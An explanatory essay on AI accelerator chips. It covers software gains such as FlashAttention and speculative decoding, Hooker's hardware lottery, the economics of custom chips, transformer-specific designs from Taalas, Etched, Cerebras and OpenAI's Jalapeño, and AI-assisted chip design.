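The simplest form of software catch-up is better code for the same computation, which can be seen in the industry benchmark MLPerf when a company submits the same chip twice. In March 2024 Nvidia reported that its H100 GPUs ran GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, nearly three times as fast as six months earlier because it had rewritten its inference software. Training improved more slowly. In June 2024, 512 H100s were 27 per cent faster at training the benchmark's version of GPT-3 than a year before.

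Training has less room for such gains. Google used 46 per cent of its TPUs' peak arithmetic to train its PaLM model in 2022, and Meta used about 40 per cent of its GPUs' peak to train Llama 3 in 2024. Perfect code would have made those runs 2.2 and 2.5 times as fast, a one-time gain. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a sixfold gain every year, so most of that progress cannot come from tuning code for a particular chip.

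FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, is code of this kind. For a text of 1,024 words, attention produces a table of about a million scores. The usual GPU code wrote the whole table to off-chip memory, read it back for the softmax and wrote it out again. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit on the chip and keeps only running totals. On a GPT-2 model it cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. It did 13 per cent more arithmetic, so it would have looked slightly worse than the usual code if judged by the number of operations.

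Any programmable chip with some on-chip memory can use FlashAttention's method once somebody writes the code for it. Dao's version ran on Nvidia GPUs. A chip that already held all its data in on-chip memory had no off-chip memory traffic to save, so FlashAttention reduced its lead over GPUs.

Low precision means storing and multiplying shorter numbers. A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 at 4 bits. When memory limits speed, as it usually does in generating text for a few users, the smaller version can run up to four times as fast. A programmable accelerator can unpack short weights into whatever format its multipliers accept, so it gets this gain even if its designers did not anticipate the method. The arithmetic itself becomes more efficient only on chips with circuits for short numbers. Nvidia added 8-bit floating point to its GPUs in 2022 and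 4-bit later, and each addition reduced the lead of rival chips with only 16-bit multipliers.

A *mixture of experts* divides parts of a network into many smaller ones and sends each word to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each word, so it does about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of an ordinary network of its size. The chips still have to hold all the weights, and they reuse each one less. DeepSeek-V3 sends each word to 8 of 256 experts, so a batch of 1,000 words gives each expert about 31 on average, which would fill a quarter of a grid 128 multipliers wide. An accelerator with plenty of memory and fast links between chips can use the method, but a chip wired for ordinary layers cannot.

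*Speculative decoding* speeds up text generation with a second, smaller model:

1. The small model guesses the next few words, say four.
2. The large model checks all four in a single pass, which takes little longer than producing one word, because most of the time goes on loading weights.
3. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, and adds a word of its own.

If each guess has an 80 per cent chance of passing, a pass yields on average

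(1 − 0.8^5) / (1 − 0.8) = 3.4 words

instead of one. The correction in the last step is designed so that the text has the same statistics as the large model's own output. GPUs and TPUs both gain, since memory holds back both of them. A dedicated chip with enough memory bandwidth to keep its multipliers busy gains less, because the method feeds on idle multipliers.

Designs with programmable control and ordinary memory have come to support nearly everything on this list, sometimes a year or two late. Designs that beat the GPU by removing one of its weaknesses can lose their lead whenever a programmer finds a way around that weakness in software.

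### The hardware lottery

The cases so far concern whether hardware kept up with software. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) instead describes how existing hardware affects which ideas succeed. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the chips and software people already have, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but the field did not widely accept deep networks until about two decades later. Hooker attributes much of the delay to CPUs, which move data to and from memory through a narrow channel and are badly suited to large matrix products. Meanwhile, researchers who favoured symbolic AI had Lisp and Prolog, languages built for logic. In Hooker's account, GPUs ended the delay. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a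 network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another group matched it using a handful of machines with GPUs.

In the 1990s, a CNAPS chip trained neural networks about 180 times as fast as a workstation, but few people bought such hardware. Hooker attributes this to a lack of shared software and of a consumer market to pay for new versions. But LeCun recalls that only a few tasks had large labelled datasets, which no chip could have fixed. Better hardware would probably have shortened the delay without ending it.

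Software also influences which hardware gets built. Nvidia added matrix units to its GPUs in 2017, five years after AlexNet, because neural networks had become a large market. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to write software for hardware that is not yet common, such as chips that skip zeros, to help create the demand that gets it built.

According to Hooker, however, a chip only pays if its use lasts more than about three years, so designers optimise for established models. Researchers with an unusual idea have to test it on hardware built for competing models. Hooker's example from the TPU period is the capsule network.

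On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Google DeepMind engineers Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg are not persuaded that matrix multiplication became dominant on its merits. They argue that researchers now recast problems as matrix products because those run fast, and that nobody has shown that every part of intelligence can be recast that way. They also set out the opposing case, that methods which use more computing well keep improving and that a single kind of hardware lets everybody's optimisations add up. They recommend making successful chips more programmable, as Nvidia did with its graphics processors, rather than building new machines for every idea.

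As Hooker concedes, the hardware lottery is hard to prove for any particular idea, because testing it would require knowing how the idea would have fared on different hardware. With the transformer, for example, the algorithmic gain is hard to separate from the hardware fit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts the transformer's replacement of recurrent networks as a very large algorithmic gain that grows with scale. But the transformer's parallel design also suits GPUs and TPUs, which helped it reach the scale at which the gain is large.

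The loss from leaving the usual combination of chip and software is easier to measure. Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, sampled 63 to 65 functions from each of three popular neural network libraries, PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, and ran the libraries' own tests for them on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a Google TPU v3. The table gives the percentage of functions that failed some or all of their tests.

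| Library | Failed on the GPU | Failed on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22 | 29 |
| PyTorch | 8 | 44 |
| JAX | 2 | 3 |

Popular functions did no better than obscure ones. Of the PyTorch functions that ran on both the GPU and the TPU, 81 per cent were more than ten times slower on the TPU. One that sorts a list took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU. With JAX, which Google designed alongside its TPUs, 92 per cent of the functions were faster on the TPU.

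The slowdowns are probably exaggerated. A TPU's software compiles a program before running it, so a test of one small function may spend most of its time on compilation that a long training run would do only once. PyTorch's ordinary image convolution, which involves substantial computation, was only 1.5 times slower. The failures are harder to dismiss, and they come from the software. The same TPU ran 97 per cent of JAX's functions but 57 per cent of PyTorch's, so how well the chip worked for a researcher would have depended on which framework their code used.

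### When a custom chip pays for itself

Thompson and Spanuth's economic model takes the buyer's side. The buyer can have a custom chip that is much faster today but never improves, or ordinary processors that start slower and get better every year. Four quantities settle the choice:

- how many times faster the custom chip is at the start
- how fast ordinary processors improve
- how much each kind of chip costs to make
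- how many custom chips share the fixed cost of the design

The 2021 version of their paper calculates how many chips a custom design must sell to pay off. They compare the years around 2000, when ordinary processors improved by 48 per cent a year, with 2008 to 2013, when they improved by 8 per cent a year. The last two columns below are calculated with the formula for how long a lead lasts.

| Custom chip's speed-up | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year | Years the lead lasts at 48% | Years the lead lasts at 8% |
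|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 | 11.7 | 60 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 | 1.8 | 9 |

A custom chip that is a hundred times faster than an ordinary processor and has a fixed cost of $30 million breaks even at 83,000 chips, or $360 of fixed cost each. If ordinary processors improve more slowly, the custom chip stays ahead five times as long and can recover $2,000 of fixed cost per chip, so 15,000 are enough. A chip only twice as fast gains even more from the slowdown, because when ordinary processors improve by 48 per cent a year, it is ahead for less than two years, which barely covers the cost of making it.

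The table helps explain why Lisp machines were overtaken. Symbolics made between 1,000 and 2,000 of its 3600, and the Lisp design gave it a lead of about 2.1 times over a contemporary microprocessor. Designing a processor cost far less in the 1980s than Thompson and Spanuth estimate, so the table's threshold of a million is too high for that period. Even so, a maker would have needed many times Symbolics' sales for a dedicated chip to pay.

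Thompson and Spanuth expect the move to custom chips to reinforce itself. Sales of ordinary processors fund better ones, so when the users with the most to gain switch to custom chips, the market for ordinary processors shrinks and they improve more slowly. Custom chips then become worthwhile for the next group of users. Users with small markets or irregular programs are left on processors that hardly improve. GPUs have so far softened this effect for users whose work they can do, because the same chip serves games, science and neural networks, and its sales have grown enormously.

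The model makes a custom chip look safer than it is because it leaves out two risks. It holds the task constant, so it doesn't account for a change of algorithm, like the one that ended the chess chips' lead. It also ignores how hard it is for customers to move their software, a problem that Mince and colleagues measured and Graphcore ran into.

### The accelerator wall

Dedicated chips also improve from one generation to the next, and some of that improvement has nothing to do with specialisation. In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton University used the data sheets of thousands of chips to estimate how much faster a chip would get from newer transistors alone. They then divided each dedicated chip's actual gain by that estimate and credited the remaining gain to better design.

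Bitcoin mining chips improved mainly because transistors did. Speed per unit of chip area rose about 500-fold within a few years of the first mining chips. Better transistors accounted for a factor of about 300, and better design for a factor of only about 1.7. This is as one would expect, because SHA-256 is so simple a computation that designers quickly run out of things to improve. Design contributed more in convolutional networks on FPGAs, a younger field where engineers were still finding better arrangements.

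Fuchs and Wentzlaff concluded that dedicated chips will hit a limit when transistors stop improving. However, they compared dedicated chips with earlier dedicated chips, whereas a dedicated chip's lead is measured against general-purpose chips. The first Bitcoin chip far outperformed the GPUs of its day despite its older transistors, so transistors cannot explain its lead. If transistors stop improving for all chips, such a lead stays roughly the same until the computation changes.

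### How much of a chip to dedicate

Lu asks how a designer should divide a single chip between dedicated circuits and a programmable part, which may be a more useful question now that GPUs contain dedicated circuits and TPUs run programs. Lu splits the work into tasks that gain nothing from extra computing once they are complete, such as rasterising, and a share S for which extra computing keeps improving the result, such as running a larger neural network. The designer gives a share x of the chip to dedicated circuits, which do the first kind of work R times as efficiently as the programmable part.

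Both parts of the chip can do the finished work, at a combined speed of (1 − x) + Rx, or 1 + (R − 1)x. Only the programmable part, 1 − x, can do the scaling work. If one kind of work follows the other, the total time is

T = (1 − S) / (1 + (R − 1)x) + S / (1 − x)

A chip with no dedicated circuits has x = 0 and T = 1. Adding a first sliver of dedicated circuit speeds up the finished work at a rate of (1 − S)(R − 1) and slows the scaling work at a rate of S. It pays if

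(1 − S)(R − 1) > S, which rearranges to R > 1 / (1 − S)

T is convex, so if the first small amount of dedicated hardware does not lower T, a larger amount does not either. Lu's rule for fixed circuits such as the rasteriser is based on this threshold.

Take R = 10 and S = 0.5. T is lowest where the two rates balance:

9 / (1 + 9x)² = 1 / (1 − x)²

Taking square roots gives 3(1 − x) = 1 + 9x, so x = 1/6. The time is then 0.5/2.5 + 0.5/(5/6) = 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Giving a sixth of the chip to hardware that is ten times as efficient on half the work therefore saves a fifth of the time. The gain shrinks quickly as S grows. At S = 0.8 the best share is about 5 per cent and saves 2 per cent of the time, and at S = 0.9 the best share is zero.

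Lu also lets memory limit the dedicated circuits, so R falls as they take up more of the chip. The threshold stays the same, because memory doesn't limit very small dedicated circuits, but the best share of the chip to give them is smaller.

The weak point in Lu's formula is its assumption that scaling work can never move to dedicated circuits, because in neural networks it has. Matrix products grow when a developer builds a larger model, and GPUs have run them on matrix units since 2017. Suppose S = 0.9 and R = 10, for which Lu's formula says to dedicate nothing. If two-thirds of the scaling work is matrix products that a dedicated circuit can also do ten times as efficiently, the share tied to the programmable part drops to 0.3. The best share to dedicate, x, is then 26 per cent, and the time falls to 0.61 of what it would be with nothing dedicated.

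Lu would reply that a matrix unit counts as programmable hardware, and the paper does describe Google's TPU as a broad platform for matrix computation. R must then be measured against a chip that already has matrix units, which makes it much smaller. On Dally and colleagues' estimate for the V100, R is at most 1 / 0.77 = 1.3 if power limits the chip. By Lu's threshold, a dedicated circuit would then be worthwhile only if matrix products made up more than 77 per cent of the work. In BERT training on a GPU, they took 45 to 60 per cent of the time. The formula's result for the same circuit therefore reverses depending on whether the designer classes the matrix unit as dedicated or programmable.

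Lu offers the model as a way of thinking rather than a recipe for a chip, and it leaves out design time. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) write in *AI+HW 2035* that AI changes over months and hardware over years. Suppose a designer sets x to 1/6 when S is 0.5, but S has risen to 0.8 by the time the chip is in use. The running time is then 0.2/2.5 + 0.8/(5/6) = 1.04, so the chip is 4 per cent slower than one with no dedicated circuits. A designer who expects S to rise should therefore dedicate less of the chip than the formula recommends for today's S.

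The formula also leaves out price and volume, which can reverse the answer in either direction. Suppose a programmable chip costs $30,000. A dedicated chip that finishes in 0.8 of the time does 25 per cent more work, which is worth $7,500 to the buyer. If the dedicated chip costs $80 million to design and the same to make as the programmable one, the buyer breaks even at about 10,700 chips. A company that needs 5,000 should buy the programmable chip, even though the formula favours the dedicated one. At S = 0.8, where the dedicated circuit saves only 2 per cent of the time, the benefit is about $600 a chip, but a company that needs a million chips would still come out more than $500 million ahead after paying for the design.

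## Chips built for transformers, 2022 to 2026

Designers of transformer chips have to decide how much of the computation to build permanently into the hardware. The table lists the 2026 designs from most fixed to least.

| What the factory fixes | Examples | What the owner can still change |
|---|---|---|
| One finished model, including its weights | Taalas HC1 | the length of text, and small add-on sets of weights |
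| The transformer's sequence of steps | Etched | the weights and the size of the model |
| A large, fast on-chip memory in place of off-chip memory | Groq, Cerebras | the program, if the model fits |
| Matrix units with programmable cores around them | Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, OpenAI's Jalapeño | the program |
| Thousands of general threads, with matrix units added | Nvidia and AMD GPUs | the program, including work unrelated to neural networks |

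Vendors quote speeds in *tokens* per second, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Some figures are for a single user, and others are the total for all the users a chip serves at once. A chip can do very well on one measure and be ordinary on the other.

### One model wired into silicon

Taalas, a Toronto start-up founded in 2023, showed its first chip, the HC1, in February 2026. It runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) explains that Taalas encodes the weights of a finished model in the chip's transistors. The chip therefore never has to fetch weights from off-chip memory, the step that limits how fast other chips generate text.

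*The path to ubiquitous AI*, the announcement by Taalas co-founder Bajic, reports a speed of 17,000 tokens a second for one user, nearly ten times as fast as the best alternative, at a tenth of the power and a twentieth of the cost to build. According to Taalas, its own laboratory measured the HC1 and the Nvidia GPUs in the comparison, while the speeds for Groq, SambaNova and Cerebras came from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, tried the public demonstration and found it so fast that a video would have looked like a screenshot, an impression that supports the claim but is not a measurement.

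The HC1 gives slightly worse answers than a GPU running the same model, because it stores the weights in a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit formats. Bajic acknowledges this and says the next generation will use a standard 4-bit format.

A less obvious limit is the length of text. While a transformer writes, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the size of this *key-value cache* in bytes as

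2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

The version of Llama with 8 billion weights has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, its key-value cache takes 537 megabytes for 4,096 tokens and 17.2 gigabytes for 131,072. The HC1 has no high-bandwidth memory beside it, and a chip of its size cannot hold 17 gigabytes. It is about as large as an Nvidia H100 GPU and needs most of its area for the model. Cerebras's chip, 57 times the size of an H100, holds 44 gigabytes, or about 0.8 gigabytes for each H100-sized piece. Taalas tested the HC1 on 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

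### The transformer wired in, the weights left open

Etched, a Californian start-up, fixes the steps of the transformer in silicon and lets the customer load the weights (Schilling, *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip*). To justify this design, Etched calculated in 2024 that matrix multiplication used only 3.3 per cent of the transistors in an H100. A chip that runs only transformers can leave out much of the rest and fit in more multipliers. But multipliers use a far larger share of a GPU's energy than of its transistors. Dally and colleagues estimate that they use 77 per cent of the energy in the V100's matrix instruction. Extra multipliers therefore help only if the chip can power them and keep them supplied with data.

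Etched claimed in June 2024 that a server with eight of its chips would run Llama 70B at more than 500,000 tokens a second, with 2,048-token prompts and 128-token answers. At one byte per number, the key-value cache for such a prompt is about 340 megabytes, and the chips read all of it for every token of the answer. Writing 500,000 answer tokens a second would therefore mean reading 170 trillion bytes a second, or 21 trillion per chip. OpenAI's Jalapeño, which has newer memory, reaches 15.4 trillion. The claim makes sense only if Etched counted the prompt tokens too, in which case the server would write about 29,000 answer tokens a second.

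*AI Chip Architectures*, a 2026 survey by the engineer Peake, lists GPUs, Google's and Amazon's grids, Cerebras and Groq as the designs that have seen real deployment. It does not include Etched or Taalas.

### Memory on the chip

An ordinary transformer reads every weight to generate each token. Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and an H100's memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so without speculative decoding the GPU can generate at most 209 tokens a second for one user. Cerebras avoids this limit by making one chip from a whole silicon wafer and placing the memory next to its 900,000 cores. In August 2024 it advertised 1,800 tokens a second on this model and 450 on the version with 70 billion weights. Willison (2024), an outside user, confirmed the smaller model's speed in *Cerebras Inference*, getting 1,833 tokens a second from the public demonstration.

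This speed comes with limited memory capacity. The 70-billion-weight model needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, which is more than three wafers can hold. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model of 2026 with a trillion weights, needs 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits, or 12 wafers without any key-value cache. Groq's first chip had only 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 billion one-byte weights needed more than 300 of them. Groq's compiler made such large groups work by scheduling all data movement in advance, so the chips needed no time or circuitry to handle delays.

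### Programmable matrix machines

The dedicated chips with the largest deployments are the least specialised. Google released its seventh TPU, Ironwood, in November 2025, and Amazon began shipping Trainium3 a month later. According to Peake, Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs and will supply Anthropic with up to a million of them, and Anthropic also runs its Claude models on more than a million Trainium chips. Google split the next TPU generation into the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference.

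These chips have wide multiplier grids, which work best when a matrix's width is a multiple of the grid's. A matrix with 130 columns on a grid 128 wide needs two passes, and the second leaves 126 columns idle, so the grid does about half the work it could. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an article from the research company SemiAnalysis, report that TPUs, Trainium and Etched's chips all have this weakness.

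OpenAI's Jalapeño, unveiled with the chip maker Broadcom in June 2026, also uses a grid of multipliers but accepts smaller matrices. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design. Each group of cores has its own nearby slice of memory, and a separate network carries the results the groups must share. Most accelerators make programmers copy data into on-chip memory by hand, but Jalapeño's cores have caches and can run instructions out of order, as CPU cores do.

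Shan and colleagues call it a general inference chip and dispute press reports that it suits only OpenAI's models. The chip runs several other companies' models, and OpenAI's engineers showed them the game *Doom* running on it at 36 frames a second.

### Jalapeño against Nvidia's GPUs

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs on three open models. The total in the table is input plus output tokens per second per kilowatt of the chips' rated power.

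| Model | Nvidia system | Highest total per kilowatt, Jalapeño and Nvidia | Fastest speed for one user, Jalapeño and Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 and 44,960 (1.9×) | 1,459 and 535 (2.7×) |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 and 11,781 (1.7×) | 700 and 169 (4.1×) |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 and 11,862 (1.5×) | 694 and 182 (3.8×) |

OpenAI also reports that, at the GPU's fastest single-user speed, Jalapeño did 54 to 104 times as much work per kilowatt. Those ratios are large because a GPU at that setting serves very few users at once. A buyer who wants the most tokens from a power supply gets 1.5 to 1.9 times as many, as the third column shows.

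DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, which is 18.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Writing 169 tokens a second for a single user therefore requires reading 3.1 trillion bytes a second. One of these GPUs can read 8 trillion, and the model runs on many of them, so the GPUs were probably losing time to fixed delays, such as starting threads and waiting for one another. Jalapeño's designers set out to remove those delays.

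The numbers come from OpenAI. Shan and colleagues watched the runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the answers were as good as those from Nvidia chips, but they did not run their full set of tests. The runs used single requests of about 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, not the long sessions of an AI agent, which are harder to serve. Dividing by rated chip power leaves out the power used by the rest of the machine. A rack of 128 Jalapeños and its host computers draws about 160 kilowatts, or 1,250 watts per chip, compared with the chip's 700-watt rating. GPU racks have extra equipment too, and Jalapeño still led when Shan and colleagues counted all the power.

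They also object that Blackwell is the wrong comparison, since it came out in 2024 and Jalapeño will compete with Rubin, Nvidia's GPU of 2026. Rubin's peak is 17.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, at 900 to 1,150 watts for each processor die. That is 15 to 19 trillion operations per watt, close to the 19 trillion peak of an improved version of Jalapeño. Jalapeño's measured output per megawatt was higher than in the Rubin results that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published in July, and its output per dollar was about the same.

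The Rubin results used speculative decoding, unlike Jalapeño's. Shan and colleagues expect speculative decoding to cut Jalapeño's cost per token by a factor of three to five. This may be right for fast service to a few users, but the saving should be smaller at the highest throughput, when large batches leave few multipliers idle.

By August 2026 Nvidia had started shipping Rubin systems, while OpenAI had only engineering samples of the Jalapeño chip. OpenAI planned to begin using it by the end of the year, and Shan and colleagues expect most production in late 2027.

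### The case for freezing more

Transformers have been the standard design for language models since 2017, about three times as long as the three years of use that Hooker thought a chip needs to pay for itself. A company that built a chip around the general outline of a transformer in 2022 would have chosen a design that is still standard in 2026.

High inference volume also makes a narrow chip easier to pay for. An HC1 running all day at 17,000 tokens a second would generate about 1.5 billion tokens. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* puts the chip's cost at about $0.0075 per million tokens, against the $0.10 that Cerebras charged for the same model. The true gap is smaller than the 13 times these figures imply, because one is a cost and the other is a price. At Cerebras's price, the HC1 would earn about $150 a day, so if the chip and its share of a server cost $10,000, it would pay for itself in ten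 weeks.

A wired model also has to stay in demand. Bajic says Taalas can turn a model it has never seen into a chip in two months, but Llama 3.1 8B was 19 months old when the HC1 appeared. If better models cut the cost of an equally good answer threefold each year, a wired chip, which gets none of that gain, would lose a tenfold lead in 2.1 years. A two-month delay at the start would reduce the lead to 8.3 times, and the business would still work. A 19-month delay would reduce it to 1.8 times, which would not be enough. However, small models stay in use for a long time, and Cerebras was still selling access to Llama 3.1 8B in February 2026.

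### The case against, checked on recent open models

All three models in OpenAI's tests are mixtures of experts. On a chip with wired weights, the experts that a token does not use leave both multipliers and memory idle. Kaitchup reports that a set of Taalas chips, simulated but not built, would run DeepSeek R1 at 12,000 tokens a second for one user, at 7.6 cents per million tokens. That still looks cheap, but it is ten times the cost for Llama 3.1 8B, although R1 uses only 4.6 times as many weights per token.

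Attention has changed repeatedly, mostly to shrink the key-value cache. In Llama 2 7B, each of the 32 attention heads has its own keys and values, and the cache for 131,072 tokens takes 68.7 gigabytes. In Llama 3 8B, groups of heads share keys and values, which cuts the cache to a quarter of that size. DeepSeek's models compress the keys and values into a shorter list, which according to Patel and Singh makes the cache roughly ten times smaller than if every head had its own. DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, also skips most of the earlier tokens when it calculates attention. Whether a chip like Etched's can support these changes depends on how much of the attention step its designers left programmable. OpenAI had no code for DeepSeek's compressed attention until the benchmark required it. Its coding model, Codex, then wrote some, and Jalapeño's hardware did not have to change.

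Some leading open models are no longer pure transformers. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, three out of every four attention layers carry forward a fixed-size summary, much as a recurrent network does, instead of a growing cache. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models mix attention with Mamba layers, which are also recurrent. These models still consist mostly of matrix products, so they suit any chip with a matrix unit. A chip whose circuits handle only standard attention would have to send the new layers to another processor, which is how the convolution chip lost nearly all its speed on BERT.

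Number formats have moved just as fast. Nvidia's GPUs gained 4-bit floating point only two years after 8-bit, and OpenAI ran DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5 in a 4-bit format. Taalas invented its own 3-bit format because no standard existed when it started, and abandoned it after one generation.

So the open models of 2026 favor chips designed for low-precision matrix products, but not chips tied to one exact form of attention. A chip built for a single model's weights can still be profitable, since a model does not change after its release, but only if the maker is quick and the customer stays with the model.

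### Sales, purchases and closures

GPU makers have bought much of their specialised competition. At the end of 2025, Nvidia made a deal with Groq worth about $20 billion. Formally, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its leaders, while Groq kept its cloud service. The Next Platform describes the deal as a purchase, while Peake calls it an "acquihire", a deal made mainly to get a company's staff.

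AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026. 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*, reports that AMD completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions. Taalas had spent $30 million on its first product. AMD (2026) plans to combine the technology with its own GPUs. One natural use would be speculative decoding, in which a small model wired into a Taalas chip would guess tokens and a GPU would check them. An HC1 could guess four tokens in a quarter of a millisecond. But messages between separate chips can take up the time that guessing saves, according to Shan and colleagues.

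Customers of smaller makers did less well. In 2025 AMD hired the engineers of Untether AI, another Canadian inference company, and Tom's Hardware's *AMD scoops entire Untether AI chip team* reports that support for Untether's products ended. SoftBank paid $600 million for Graphcore, about a fifth of its peak valuation.

Cerebras stayed independent and now runs models for OpenAI. In February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a fast coding model, on Cerebras's chips at more than 1,000 tokens a second. OpenAI's engineers have since shown the same model running on Jalapeño, OpenAI's own chip, at 833 tokens a second (1.2 milliseconds per token). Cerebras is still ahead, but its lead is far smaller than it was over the GPUs of 2024.

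Large companies have also abandoned chips. Tesla broke up the team behind Dojo, its own training computer, in August 2025, and Elon Musk called the planned second version an evolutionary dead end. The decision was about cost and staff, as Tesla chose to put its engineers on one family of chips for both cars and data centres. Musk said in January 2026 that work on a third Dojo would restart. Shan and colleagues write that Meta's and Microsoft's chip programmes have yet to succeed, even though both companies have worked on them for much longer than OpenAI has worked on its own.

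Patel and Singh estimate that GPUs earn about 80 per cent of AI accelerator revenue, and cite a projection that Nvidia alone will hold 70 to 75 per cent of the market through the decade. GPUs' share of the world's AI computing power is probably lower, because Google and Amazon use many of their own chips without paying Nvidia's profit margin.

### Nine months from design to tape-out

OpenAI (2026) says that Jalapeño went from initial design to *tape-out*, when a finished design goes to the factory, in nine months, with help from OpenAI's own AI models. The company believes this is the fastest such project for an advanced high-performance chip. The usual time is one and a half to two years according to Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, and two to three years according to HotHardware, in *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*.

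The chip's development time depends on where the count starts. Shan and colleagues give about 16 months from the hiring of the first engineers in mid-2024 to the tape-out in November 2025. Tom's Hardware reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Broadcom had already worked together for more than 18 months. Broadcom also reused its own earlier circuit designs, which Shilov gives as another reason for the speed. The best-documented contributions of AI are fairly modest, and include an 8 per cent smaller vector unit and a 10 per cent smaller matrix unit. OpenAI also describes faster rounds of measurement and checking, but only in general terms.

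The nine months also exclude the wait for the factory after the design is fixed. If OpenAI starts using Jalapeño at the end of 2026, that will be 13 months after tape-out, and large volumes will come later still. Without AI, Google took 15 months from starting the design of its first TPU to using it in its data centres, though that chip was much simpler.

OpenAI still gained a valuable 9 to 27 months compared with the usual times. If GPUs improve by 50% each year, they would become 1.4 to 2.5 times better over that period. Jalapeño was about level with Rubin in tokens per dollar, so the same chip released a year later would have started out behind.

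*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026), a paper from Nvidia's research division, proposes a much larger change. It argues that AI systems can shorten the search for a chip's basic design from more than ten months to less than ten weeks. Human teams seriously consider perhaps 50 to 100 designs per generation, whereas the proposed system would generate and test thousands a week. Designers could then fit the chip to current models instead of guessing what models will look like in three years.

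In one of Sankaralingam's experiments, a language model received the description of a design problem but not the published solution. Over 165 independent runs, it produced a workable mechanism 95 per cent of the time. It found the published solution in 32 per cent of the runs and a valid alternative in 64 per cent. Some of the published solutions may have been in its training data, and people had already stated the problems, which Sankaralingam considers the scarce skill. The weeks also cover only the choice of a design, before detailed circuit design, checking and manufacturing. *Design Conductor 2.0*, whose AI agent produced a working accelerator design in 80 hours, suggests that AI can shorten the circuit work and the checking too. Manufacturing would then take up most of the schedule.

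Reading a prompt mostly needs arithmetic, while writing the answer mostly needs memory bandwidth. Sankaralingam says the whole industry took years too long to build separate chips for the two, which could have given 1.8 to 2.5 times the throughput. OpenAI built one chip for both, even though it had detailed records of its own traffic. According to Shan and colleagues, it did so because the balance between reading and writing keeps shifting, and a fixed split would leave one group of chips idle. Nvidia had merged its vertex and pixel processors for the same reason. An automated search that fits chips to today's traffic could easily choose separate chips that no longer suit the traffic a year later.

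Nvidia could also design chips faster, and its next GPU would then arrive sooner too. AI-written software may help newcomers more than faster design does, since a lack of software did so much damage to Graphcore. OpenAI reports that Codex and a GPT model got three open models running well on Jalapeño within two months, although nobody had planned for them. For some parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by OpenAI's experts. By August 2026, results for newer and larger open models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, had been published on Nvidia and AMD chips but not on Jalapeño.
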